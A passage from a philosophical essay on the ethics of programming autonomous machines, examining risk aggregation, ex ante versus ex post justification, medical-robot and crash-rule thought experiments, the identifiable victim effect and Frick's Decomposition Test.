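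Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, discusses a general form of this difficulty, which he calls the agglomeration problem. Small risks that someone ignores separately can add up to a risk that is too large to ignore. In his example, an official setting a speed limit may think the public so unlikely to be careless on weekdays that she can ignore the risk, and think the same about weekends, yet think it quite likely that they will be careless at one time or the other. Lee-Stronach argues that she must first decide which risks matter morally. If she is worried that some group, such as children at weekends, bears an unfair share of the danger, she should look at each period separately. If the danger is spread evenly over everyone, she may care only about whether the harm happens at all.

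A carmaker seems closer to the second case, since it writes one program and spreads the danger over everybody near its cars. But it would be strange if the answer depended on who chose the settings. If 100,000 owners each programmed their own car, each would have only a 0.01% risk of causing a death and so could ignore the constraint, yet about ten people would still die.

The argument still works for very rare situations. If each car has a one in a billion chance of meeting one, a fleet of 100,000 has a chance of about 0.01%, the probability Talbot, Jenkins and Purves started with. But the argument also depends on their premise that constraints weaken faster than benefits. Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if our reasons to avoid harming and to benefit differed in this way. They add that the premise is controversial even among people who think that no number of headaches could justify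 a death.

### How a strict constraint can allow for risk

One motive for such a premise is that strict constraints are hard to reconcile with everyday risks, since almost anything we do has some chance of killing someone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others may become absurdly demanding or irrelevant to decisions once they take probabilities into account.

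Treating a death as infinitely bad does not help. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, with chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of causing a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death is infinitely bad, any positive chance of one is too, so all three drugs count as equally bad.

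In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that people who give life absolute priority can deal with risk by using ordinary expected utility theory, in which we choose the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Lee-Stronach works through a version of this in his thesis, using only finite values. Saving a life is worth 10 units, and each headache cured adds less than the one before, so the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. If the results are certain, saving a life is therefore better than curing any number of headaches. But a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life has an expected value of only $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, so a charity that is certain to cure headaches worth about 5 units is the better choice. Someone who holds this view can therefore take small risks with life without discounting the risk of death more steeply than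 anything else.

The same approach contradicts Talbot, Jenkins and Purves about rare situations. Suppose a machine will kill one person to cure $n$ headaches if a situation arises that has probability $p$. The death then counts for $p \times 10$ and the cures for $p \times V(n)$, where $V(n)$ is the total value of the cures and is always less than 10. The death weighs more however small $p$ is. In general, if one result is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second, other things being equal. This follows from Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Francis and Karhu point out that Independence rules out the kind of discounting that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves need.

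A drug that nearly always works and very occasionally kills has a likely benefit and an unlikely harm, so the rarity of the harm can justify taking the risk. In a program for rare collisions, the benefit and the harm are equally unlikely, because neither occurs unless the collision does. The rarity of the collision gives no reason to ignore the constraint unless one already accepts the disputed premise.

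Smith objects that finite values give different people's wellbeing different weight, since the millionth person's headache counts for less than the first person's. Lee-Stronach finds that the agglomeration problem also comes back. Suppose you have already paid to cure many headaches and then receive the same sum to donate again. If the earlier cures count, further ones are worth about 0.001, and you should give to the charity with a 1% chance of saving a life. If the count starts again with every choice, you should pay to cure headaches a second time. A carmaker that valued minor benefits in this way would have to decide whether to count them for each car or across the fleet, and its decision could change which program was best.

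### Judging the disposition

If the morality of the act does not determine how we may program a machine, something else has to, and Francis and Karhu suggest the Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. Under this thesis, it is permissible to program an autonomous system to do something in a choice situation if and only if it would be permissible for an impartial human, facing the same pattern of choice situations, to acquire a disposition to do it in that situation. In the case of the hostage robots, the human would be an officer who could take a pill that made her shoot everyone in any hostage situation. If she may take the pill because everybody will know and nobody will then take hostages, the department may program the robots in the same way.

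The words "the same pattern" matter for fleets. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, lists the difference between doing something once and doing it many times as a separate way programming might fail to reduce to acting, in its announcement of a talk by Karhu. The new thesis allows for this difference. The right comparison for a carmaker is a person who expects to meet the situation about ten times and should consider the disposition's effects over all of them.

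Francis and Karhu are not sure that the replacement is true. Acting morally may be part of living a good life, in which case an immoral disposition is bad for the person who has it, and nothing similar applies to a machine. It may also be bad for the world to contain people with immoral dispositions, such as someone who is disposed to torture llamas but will never meet one. And it may be bad in itself when people act wrongly, but not when machines do what would be wrong for a person. Francis and Karhu do not think these reasons are decisive, because it is unclear whether any of the three really makes a disposition bad. Published replies to their paper are hard to find.

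Each of the three doubts, if sound, supports the view that we may sometimes program a machine with a disposition that it would be wrong for us to acquire. But where the program could misfire, there is also a reason against doing so. The officer who took the pill might still hesitate at the door if she saw that the kidnapper was a boy with a toy gun. A robot would hesitate only if its makers had anticipated this or had trained it well enough to recognise the mistake.

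## Does it matter that the victims are unknown when the rule is written?

Francis and Karhu use the example of a medical robot to argue against the narrower version of the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which covers only programs that change nobody's behaviour.

### Three patients and one drug

Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious and have the same rare disease. Their blood types are A, B and AB, respectively. The disease will soon develop into an A, B or AB stage, which are equally likely, and all three patients will reach the same stage. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A robot can give either all three patients or none of them a drug that would cure the two who would otherwise die but kill the one who would otherwise live.

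| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

The drug cuts each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. It also cuts the number of deaths from two to one, whatever the stage.

In Case One, a doctor directs the robot and knows that the disease has reached the A stage. If she gives the drug, she kills Ali, who was in no danger, to save Bianca and Annabelle. Francis and Karhu expect most people to balk at this, even many who would turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one. Foot and Thomson both condemned the similar act of running a machine whose gas will save five dying patients when its fumes are sure to kill a healthy person in another room.

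In Case Two, the disease has already developed, but the doctor does not know its stage and must decide at once. Giving the drug seems permissible, since it halves each patient's risk.

In Case Three, the disease has not developed yet, and a programmer must decide irreversibly whether the robot will give the drug when it does. The stage will be clear by then, but nobody knows it now. The programmer has the same information as the doctor in Case Two, and so seems to have the same justification. Yet the robot will face the same choice as the doctor in Case One, and will do what that doctor is not permitted to do. If these verdicts are right, the thesis is false even when the program deters nobody.

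The verdict on Case Two most needs defending. The doctor knows that she will kill exactly one patient but not which one, and it is not obvious why that ignorance should make the killing acceptable.

### One dose at a time

Francis and Karhu defend it by adapting an argument from *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) by Hare, a philosopher at MIT. Hare starts with the idea that when you deal with one person, you may do whatever is best for that person given the odds. Dealing with a group might then amount to dealing with many individuals in this way.

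In Case Four, the doctor again does not know the stage, but she has three drugs. Each works like the original one but affects only one patient. The argument then goes:

1. The doctor may give Ali his drug, because it cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else.
2. She may do the same for Bianca and for Annabelle, whether or not the others have had theirs.
3. So she may give all three drugs at once.
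4. Giving all three has the same effects as giving the single drug in Case Two, so she may give that too.
5. The programmer in Case Three has the same information, so he may program the robot to give it.

One might object to step 1 that if the drug kills Ali, the doctor has killed him, whereas without it she would only have let him die. Francis and Karhu compare the case of an unconscious patient whose cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him, while an operation would have a 1/3 chance of killing him. If the operation were only slightly safer than the cancer, perhaps the surgeon should not operate. But it would be absurd to leave him with an extra 1/3 chance of death just to make sure he does not die in surgery.

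A critic who accepts this and still condemns the drug in Case Two will probably have to deny step 3. Permission to do each of several things is not always permission to do all of them. A hospital may promise its last bed to either of two patients, but not to both. But there the first promise makes the second one wrong, whereas Ali's dose does not change what Bianca's will do for her. Each dose does raise the doctor's chance of having killed someone, from 1/3 after the first to 2/3 after the second and certainty after the third, but it also lowers the expected number of deaths, from 2 to 5/3, then to 4/3, then to 1. So the critic has to say one of two things that are hard to accept. Either the doctor must leave Annabelle at double the risk because two other people have had their medicine, or she may press three buttons one after another but may not press one button that does the same thing.

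The doctor takes every risk into account. She accepts a large risk to Ali because it replaces a larger risk to Ali, and that reason is just as good when she has three patients. The argument therefore does not repeat the mistake of the carmaker that assessed its 100,000 cars one at a time and overlooked ten deaths because each risk was small.

Step 4 may be a better target for a critic. If the doctor in Case Four learned the stage, she could treat the two patients in danger, leave out the third, and lose nobody. In Case Two, she would learn that she can save two patients only by killing the third. A review of one of Hare's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a choice with a hidden conflict between people may call for a different decision from a choice with no conflict, even if everyone's prospects are the same. Hare favours going by people's prospects over deferring to what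 you would think if you were better informed, but calls the choice between these views "a difficult, open problem". The critic would still have to explain why a conflict that the doctor cannot see should count for more than halving the risk to every patient.

One can also accept the argument as far as Case Two and object only to step 5. The philosopher Johann Frick's Decomposition Test provides a basis for this objection, since it requires each stage of a procedure to be justifiable to everyone when it happens.

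### Deciding as you would if you knew

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) defends a principle that rules out the drug in Case Two as well. Under its Principle of Full Information, if you know that you would rightly prefer one option to another however the facts turned out, you should prefer it now. Suppose the doctor would be right to withhold the drug if she knew that the stage was A, because it would kill Ali. She would be equally right to withhold it at the B stage, for Bianca's sake, and at the AB stage, for Annabelle's. She does not know the stage, but she knows that she would rightly withhold the drug whichever stage it was. So she should withhold it now, and the programmer presumably should not program the robot to give it.

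Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve developed the principle for a case about sharing benefits. Adam and Bill, both ten, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them one of two medicines. One would leave both boys with considerably impaired sight, which has a utility of 0.8 for each. The other would leave one boy with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), with even odds on which boy gets which. The gamble has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.825$ for each boy, so it is better for both ex ante. But Teresa cares about the worse off, so if she knew which boy would do badly, she would rightly choose the medicine that gives both 0.8. She already knows she would choose this whichever boy it was, so under the principle she should reject the gamble.

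Teresa might defend the gamble by saying that a guardian for each boy, knowing only what she knew, would have agreed to it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians would agree only because they were ignorant. Fully informed guardians would disagree, and Teresa would side with the one whose boy was going to do badly. If she could find out the facts without sacrificing anything, she ought to, and she could not justify the gamble to the losing boy by saying that she had not looked.

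This is a strong argument against choosing to stay ignorant, but the programmer in Case Three has no way to find out. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that someone whose job is to look after each person's expected interests, as a doctor's may be, can have good reason to go by those interests. That exception might cover the medical robot. It seems harder to apply to a car, since the manufacturer does not act on behalf of the pedestrians.

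The principle also does not determine whether to give each separate dose in Case Four. Ali's drug is bad for him at the A stage and good for him at the other two, so the doctor cannot tell what she would do if she knew the stage. Hare's argument therefore does not assume that the principle is false. But the doctor could give one dose after another without breaking the principle and end up with a combination that, under the principle, she must rank below doing nothing.

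Supporters of the principle can still take chances into account. Some philosophers think an unequal outcome is less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. If they are right, a full description of the outcome has to mention that chance, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that this could make Teresa's gamble the better choice. By the same reasoning, killing Ali under a rule that had given him the same chance as everyone else might be less bad than killing him in Case One.

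Francis and Karhu's main reply to the principle is an example about painkillers. Many people think that we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches, and Voorhoeve is a leading defender of this view. Yet people take millions of mild painkillers every day for minor pains, and the extra traffic from delivering them is bound to kill at least a few people. If we knew who was going to die, we would have to cancel the deliveries, whoever it was. So the principle seems to imply that we should cancel them now, which hardly anyone believes.

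A defender could answer that the principle strictly applies only when the verdict is the same in every possible case, and there is always a tiny chance that the painkiller deliveries will kill nobody. But a carmaker's fleet is also only nearly certain to kill someone, so the same exception would cover most real software. If we extend the principle to near-certainties, it rules out the deliveries again. The defender could instead give up the claim about headaches and deaths, which seems more promising.

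### Harsanyi's result

The Principle of Full Information conflicts with a rule called ex ante Pareto, which says to choose an option if it gives everybody better prospects than any other. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 helps to explain why the two are hard to combine. As Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) put it in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto and ranks social options by their expected utility must rank them by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities. Fleurbaey later proved a version that replaces the assumption about expected utility with a weaker one like the Principle of Full Information. Francis and Karhu conclude that, given a few minor assumptions, only utilitarians can consistently accept both the principle and ex ante Pareto.

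The case of Adam and Bill shows roughly how this works. Suppose Teresa accepts both rules, treats the boys alike, and thinks that 0.8 for each is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. She can give each boy 0.8 or toss a coin to decide who gets 1 and who gets 0.65. Under the Principle of Full Information, she has to refuse the coin toss, because she would prefer the equal outcome however the coin landed. Under ex ante Pareto, she has to accept it, because it gives each boy an expected 0.825. To keep both rules, she has to stop preferring the equal outcome, which has the smaller total (1.6 against 1.65). The same conflict arises whenever an unequal outcome has the larger total, because tossing a coin for the larger share then gives each boy better prospects than sharing equally. Teresa can therefore keep both rules only if she always goes by the total, however unequal the result. Fleurbaey,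 in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls this indifference to distribution the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism.

In the medical case, the moral constraint against killing Ali takes the place of Teresa's concern for equality. Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they would give the drug in Case One too. On their view, one death is better than two, so a person may do what the robot does, and the Reduction to Acts Thesis still holds. Everyone else has to give up a principle. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give up ex ante Pareto in cases like Teresa's, while Francis and Karhu reject the Principle of Full Information. Francis and Karhu's position seems easier to accept here, because the alternative is to let two patients die when the drug would have halved everybody's risk. They claim only that a benefit to everyone ex ante provides some justification for an action, not that it always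 makes the action permissible.

Whether a choice improves everyone's prospects depends on how we pick out the people concerned. The drug improves the prospects of Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, but it is a disaster for "the patient who would have lived". *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the definition of ex ante Pareto is incomplete, and that one way of completing it makes the principle a version of utilitarianism. Software also raises a practical difficulty. The three patients have equal chances, but a crash rule may be better for car passengers than for cyclists, which makes it harder to derive such rules from a fair agreement.

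### Do people care more about identified victims?

A sceptic might suspect that Case One seems worse than Case Two only because we know Ali's name. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical. Psychologists call the tendency to do more for identified people the identifiable victim effect. Whether people should have this tendency is a separate question.

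Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to test for the effect without telling anyone about the victim. They gave each student in a laboratory $10, then took it back from a random half. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give and others drew it afterwards, but nobody learned who the partner was. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. In a field experiment, people who had just earned $5 could donate to a housing charity. They gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family that would benefit and $2.33 if it had not yet chosen, although they never learned which family it was.

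This resembles the difference between Case Two, where the stage already determines who will die, and Case Three, where nothing does yet. Francis and Karhu treat those cases alike. Other experiments compared detailed descriptions with vague ones. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) found that people gave $2.83 after seeing a picture and description of one hungry girl, but $1.17 after reading statistics about famine. In *The identified victim effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that identifying sick children made people willing to give more when there was only one child, but not when there were eight.

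*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correlation fell to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues reanalysed these results to account for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Maier's group also repeated the experiment with the hungry girl, and FORRT's public record of replications, *Sympathy and callousness*, lists that attempt as failed. Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment and found no effect either.

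The table compares these results by the share of the variation in giving that identification accounts for. The figures for Small and Loewenstein are calculated from the averages and spreads they reported.

| Study | Sample | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | 76 people | about 8% |
| Small and Loewenstein, field | 234 people | about 2% |
| Small and colleagues | 121 people | 6% |
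| Kogut and Ritov, one child compared with eight | about 110 people | 6% |
| Lee and Feeley | 41 results | 0.25% |
| Maier and colleagues, reanalysis | the same results | less than 0.001% |
| Maier and colleagues, replication | a large sample | 0.0% (at most about 0.3%) |
| Majumder and colleagues | 930 people | 0.0% |

Both replications asked about imaginary donations. Majumder and colleagues also capped the amount at $5, and many people chose the maximum, which could have hidden a difference. But *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review from VU Amsterdam which found that the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments, where people gave real money. On average, the effect on donations is probably very small or zero. Neither replication tested Small and Loewenstein's comparison between a recipient already chosen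 and one not yet chosen.

These results make it a little harder to dismiss the verdict on Case One as a reaction to a name, although giving money is very different from killing a patient. They do not affect the argument for the drug, because the fall from 2/3 to 1/3 would be the same if everyone cared equally about all three patients. Even a strong effect would not have shown whom we should treat differently. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so people could become consistent by giving more to statistical victims or less to identified ones. When the researchers taught people about the effect, donations for the girl fell to $1.36, while donations for famine victims in general barely changed, at $1.26.

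Doctors who set policy are closer to the programmer's position than donors are. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* cites a 1990 study by Redelmeier and Tversky, in which physicians were more likely to recommend additional low-cost tests and in-person visits for an individual patient than for patients in general. A doctor might therefore write a rule that she would not follow when treating an individual patient.

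Handing such decisions to a language model would not necessarily make them more consistent. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports nearly 52,000 trials on 16 models, many of which asked the model to allocate up to $5 of a charity's money. On average, the models favoured identified victims by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice Lee and Feeley's figure for people faced with a single victim. Some models trained to follow instructions favoured them by as much as 1.56, while models specialised for reasoning favoured unidentified victims by up to 0.85. Asking models to reason step by step nearly tripled the preference for identified victims, from 0.15 to 0.41, and only instructions to reason as a utilitarian reliably removed it.

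## Can a rule that benefits everyone in advance still be wrong to carry out?

T. M. Scanlon thought that a rule could benefit everyone in advance and still be wrong to carry out. He is the best-known defender of contractualism, which holds that an action is right if we could justify it to every person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes the kind of rule that worried him, one that forces a tiny, randomly chosen minority to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone might have reason to want this rule, because each person is far more likely to gain from the research than to be experimented on. But it still seems wrong to experiment on people who refuse. Scanlon therefore compared rules ex post, by the burdens people actually end up with.

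Johann Frick objects that judging ex post gives the wrong answer about vaccines. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The risky one gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. Contractualists do not add up different people's complaints, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. If we judge ex post, we should therefore choose the safe vaccine. But anyone choosing for a single child would take the risky one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with invented values. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. Frick concludes that we should go by each person's prospects,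 and Scanlon later came to agree. Frick still had to explain the medical experiments.

### The Decomposition Test

His explanation is the Decomposition Test, which he published in 2015. It applies to procedures with distinct stages, each involving a voluntary act by an agent or a stand-in for one, such as a programmed machine. We may adopt such a procedure only if, at every stage, we could justify what happens then to each person. The rule about experiments fails because at some point a doctor has to operate on an unwilling person whose good prospects are gone. The risky vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything more to the children after the injections.

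Frick includes machines because of a case he calls Automatic Experiment. A hundred children have paraplegia. A doctor can do nothing or start an automatic process that chooses ten of them by a fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick compares this with a pill that would kill ten of the hundred and cure the rest. Both options give each child a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death, which we are to assume is a good bet for a child with paraplegia. Frick thinks the doctor may hand out the pill but may not start the process. A human doctor may not perform the experiments even after a fair lottery, and Frick does not see why it should be different if a machine performs them.

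The medical robot from the previous section fails the test too. Once the disease has reached the A stage, the robot kills Ali to save Bianca and Annabelle, and nobody could justify that to Ali at the time.

Francis and Karhu reply that it is a category mistake to ask whether a machine's behaviour is justified. They agree that killing someone with a drone is no better than killing him with your bare hands, but they say it is the decision to send the drone that needs justifying. Once we have assessed the decisions to program a machine, deploy it and so on, there is nothing left to assess. In Automatic Experiment, only the doctor's decision to start the process needs justifying, and she makes it before anyone knows who the ten will be.

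Frick could avoid this objection by rewording the test to forbid people from starting a process if they would not be justified in carrying out its later stages themselves. This version imposes no duties on machines, but it nearly restates the Reduction to Acts Thesis, so it can hardly serve as an independent argument for it. Support for the thesis has to come from cases like Automatic Experiment.

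Francis and Karhu try to remove that support with a variant called Postmortem Experiment. The doctor can press a button that immediately kills ten of the hundred children at random. Researchers will then experiment on the bodies and learn how to cure the other ninety, and none of the children objects to this use of their bodies after death. Each stage seems to pass the test, since pressing the button improves every child's prospects and the later experiments harm nobody. Yet if it is wrong to start the automatic process, it seems just as wrong to press the button. Francis and Karhu conclude that both acts are wrong because they involve killing children to use their bodies, and that the test does not help to explain this.

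This is a good reply to Frick's argument from Automatic Experiment, but it does not refute his test. The automatic process could be wrong for two reasons, only one of which applies to the button. To show that the second reason exists, though, Frick would need a case in which what a machine does is clearly wrong even though nobody is used. Francis and Karhu's explanation also fits the other examples. Nobody needs the bodies of the children who die from the pill, and Bianca and Annabelle would recover just as well if Ali survived the drug. But if their explanation is correct, a program can be wrong even though it is good for everyone in advance, so they need some way to tell which programs are wrong.

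### The survival lottery

The philosopher John Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), imagined a scheme that challenges any attempt to justify a rule by appealing to people's prospects. Surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Y is dying because he needs a heart and Z because he needs lungs, and they propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and natural deaths have not supplied the organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill him for his organs. Far fewer people would die early, so everyone might have a better chance of reaching old age. Singer, in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, adds that one body could save four or five people and that refusing to join seems imprudent, at least at first glance.

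Harris considers several objections on behalf of the healthy. They might live in terror of the call, but their chance of receiving it might be smaller than their present chance of dying on the roads, which does not terrify most of them. They might object that killing is worse than letting die, but Y and Z deny this, since they think a society that could save them and refuses has killed them. Harris finds an appeal to self-defence the most promising. If I may have a stranger killed to save two people, others may have me killed to save two more. But this is an odd complaint against a scheme that makes me more likely to survive. Harris suspects that we may have no objection left except the feeling that the lottery is wrong.

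Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, use the lottery to argue against Gogoll and Müller's proposal for a compulsory harm-minimising setting in every car. The reasoning behind the proposal is much the same as that behind the lottery. You do not know whether you will be the one person or part of the larger group, so you should want the rule with the fewest victims.

A defender of the car setting can answer that the lottery uses people's bodies and the car does not. Y and Z can reply that they do not want anyone to die and only want a couple of the chosen person's organs, and that they would gladly take artificial ones. This may work against a ban on aiming at someone's death, but not against a ban on taking his body for other people's benefit. When a car swerves away from three pedestrians and hits a cyclist, hitting the cyclist does not help save the pedestrians,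 because they would be just as safe if the other lane were empty. It would be different if a lorry with failed brakes were steered into an occupied car to stop the lorry. Most crash rules do not depend on using people in this way, so someone can reject the lottery and still defend those rules by appeal to people's prospects.

### The ambulance that will not stop

That answer does not help with a case that *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) adapts from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an on-board AI and special brakes. The AI makes it impossible to stop for someone in the way if stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to walk on its roads and to need an ambulance, so the purchase could improve everybody's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong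 for the town to run such a service. They compare it with Foot's example of a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop.

Nobody uses the pedestrian here, since the patients would reach the hospital even sooner on an empty road. So this may be the case that Frick needs. MacAskill and Mogensen consider an explanation like his, that the AI stands in for a human driver and so is bound by the same constraints. They reject it because the purchase seems just as bad if the town buys the ambulance for another reason, such as efficiency, or if the law requires all vehicles to be self-driving and nobody thinks of the AI as a substitute driver. These variations show that the town's motive is not what makes the purchase wrong. But they are weaker objections to Frick's test,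 which seems to count any programmed machine as a stand-in, whatever its buyers intended.

Francis and Karhu do not claim that a benefit to everyone ex ante is always enough, so other considerations could outweigh it. Someone who approves of the medical robot could object to the ambulance only if these considerations weigh more heavily against the ambulance than against the drug. The number of people killed and saved does not explain the difference, because an ambulance with two patients on board kills one person to save two, exactly as the drug does.

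A better candidate is the source of the danger. The drug changes how the disease behaves, so it redirects an existing threat, like the bystander who turns the trolley, whereas the ambulance brings a new threat to somebody who was crossing the road. But if redirecting the disease were enough to make the drug permissible, the doctor who knew the stage could give it too. She would then be allowed to do whatever the robot does, and the counterexample to the Reduction to Acts Thesis would disappear. Francis and Karhu would have to say that the drug is permissible only because it both redirects an existing threat and improves everyone's chances. That position is coherent, but it looks rather as if it were designed to fit the verdicts.

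Hübner and White favour stronger protection for bystanders. They would supplement harm minimisation with constraints that protect people not involved in the impending crash. One of their arguments for these constraints relies on Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties.

One could also accept the ambulance. According to Francis and Karhu, Gogoll and Müller seem happy to allow whatever is in everyone's interest ex ante. Someone who takes this view can say that we object to the ambulance because we imagine the pedestrian in front of it and forget the patients who would die in an ordinary one. This argument is hard to refute, but it could also be made for the survival lottery.

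### Many small benefits against one life

Rüger makes a different objection, that going by prospects can sacrifice someone's life for benefits that are small for each person. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose between two options. He can shoot at the last box, which is made of ordinary glass, and kill the person inside. Or he can shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will deflect the bullets but shatter, leaving each of those hostages slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, a contractualist would say to save her, because no single hostage's disfigurement is nearly as bad as her death.

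Suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Shooting at the last box gives each hostage an expected value of $\tfrac{25}{26} \times 10 \approx 9.62$, and shooting at the others gives $\tfrac{1}{26} \times 10 + \tfrac{25}{26} \times 9.5 \approx 9.52$. If you go by each hostage's prospects, you must let the person in the last box die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter, and he thinks a contractualist who accepts this conclusion has begun adding up small harms after all.

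The glass does change what the hostages would ask for. Rüger agrees that all 26 would want the shot at the last box if they cared only about their own interests and accepted these values. Anyone who refused to take the shot would overrule all of them for the sake of a person who had asked for it. The example seems worse partly because of its numbers, since few people would run a 1 in 26 risk of death to avoid a slight disfigurement. If the risk were one in ten million, accepting it would seem more like driving to the shops.

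### Switching the program off

Suppose the hospital was right to program the medical robot, and the disease has now reached the A stage. The robot is about to give the drug, and a doctor could save Ali by stopping it. If it would be wrong to kill Ali for the sake of the other two, it seems that the doctor should stop the robot. Francis and Karhu call this the circumvention problem. The police faced a similar difficulty with the hostage robots once deterrence had failed. Francis and Karhu do not think it is enough to reply that such situations are rare.

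One answer is to make interference impossible, as the police had to do. The hospital's reasons for writing the program are also reasons to lock it.

If the hospital cannot lock the program, and the programmer knows that someone will stop the robot whatever the stage turns out to be, she has no reason to write it. The Reduction to Acts Thesis then holds in practice for any machine that people can override. This answer is consistent, but it leaves each patient with twice the risk of death, because the staff's scruples keep them from letting the robot finish. The patients are in much the same position as Parfit's driver in the desert, who would be better off if he could bind himself to a promise.

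The remaining answer is to stand by the earlier choice, which philosophers call resolute choice. Francis and Karhu compare it with a lottery for resources. Ten people can have 10 units each, or eight can have 12 while two have 5. If a fair lottery decides who gets the smaller shares, the unequal division gives each person an expected $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 5 = 10.6$ units. After the draw, it seems that we should respect the result, even though we could still divide everything equally and that might have been best without a lottery. Similarly, we might be permitted to leave the program running because it was justifiable to everyone in advance, perhaps even if somebody else wrote it.

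The comparison is less convincing when the losers die. Frick's doctor may not experiment on the ten children even though she chose them fairly, so a fair draw does not by itself make a killing permissible. But Francis and Karhu need to show only that it is permissible not to interfere. Suppose a nurse who had no part in programming the robot is standing beside its off switch. If she leaves it running, she lets one patient die, and if she switches it off, two patients die of their disease. A constraint against killing gives her little reason to switch it off. The programmer's inaction is harder to defend, because Ali will die from something she started and could still stop. Like someone who has laid a mantrap and sees a person walking towards it, she cannot say that she is merely standing by.

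The problem is less pressing for cars because nobody has time to intervene during a collision. The company can change its software between crashes, but it still cannot identify the people the change will affect.

### When people's chances differ

In the medical robot and town ambulance examples, everyone has the same chances. Few real crash rules would achieve that. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, everyone walks equally often, and each year there are ten crashes in which a driverless car must kill either three pedestrians or its one passenger. A rule that protects passengers would kill 30 pedestrians a year, so everyone's annual risk of being killed this way would be 3 in 10,000. A rule that minimises deaths would kill ten passengers a year. If everyone also rides equally often, each person's risk would fall to 1 in 10,000, so everybody should prefer the second rule.

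If only 20,000 people ride, those ten deaths all fall on them:

| Yearly risk of death | Protect passengers | Minimise deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person, if all 100,000 ride | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each rider, if 20,000 ride | 3 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Each non-rider, if 20,000 ride | 3 in 10,000 | 0 |

Minimising deaths still saves 20 lives a year, but it is no longer in everyone's interest, because riders are safer if the cars protect passengers. In general, suppose $k$ such crashes happen each year among $N$ people, of whom $r$ ride, and each crash sets $m$ pedestrians against one passenger. A rider's yearly risk of being killed is $km/N$ if the cars protect passengers and $k/r$ if they minimise deaths, so she gains from minimising deaths only if $r/N > 1/m$. With three pedestrians in each crash, more than a third of the town would have to ride. The share would have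 to be larger still if riders walked less than other people. If they walked half as much, their yearly risk when the cars protect passengers would be only about 1.7 in 10,000.

When no rule is best for everybody, the argument from people's prospects does not select one. Frick would then choose the rule that leaves the weakest complaint. Riders can complain that minimising deaths adds 2 in 10,000 to their risk, but non-riders can complain that protecting passengers adds 3 in 10,000 to theirs, so the cars should minimise deaths. This result reverses if fewer than about a sixth of the town rides. If only 10,000 people ride, for example, minimising deaths gives each of them a risk of 10 in 10,000, and their complaint rises to 7 in 10,000. Frick would then have the cars protect passengers, and 20 more people would die every year.

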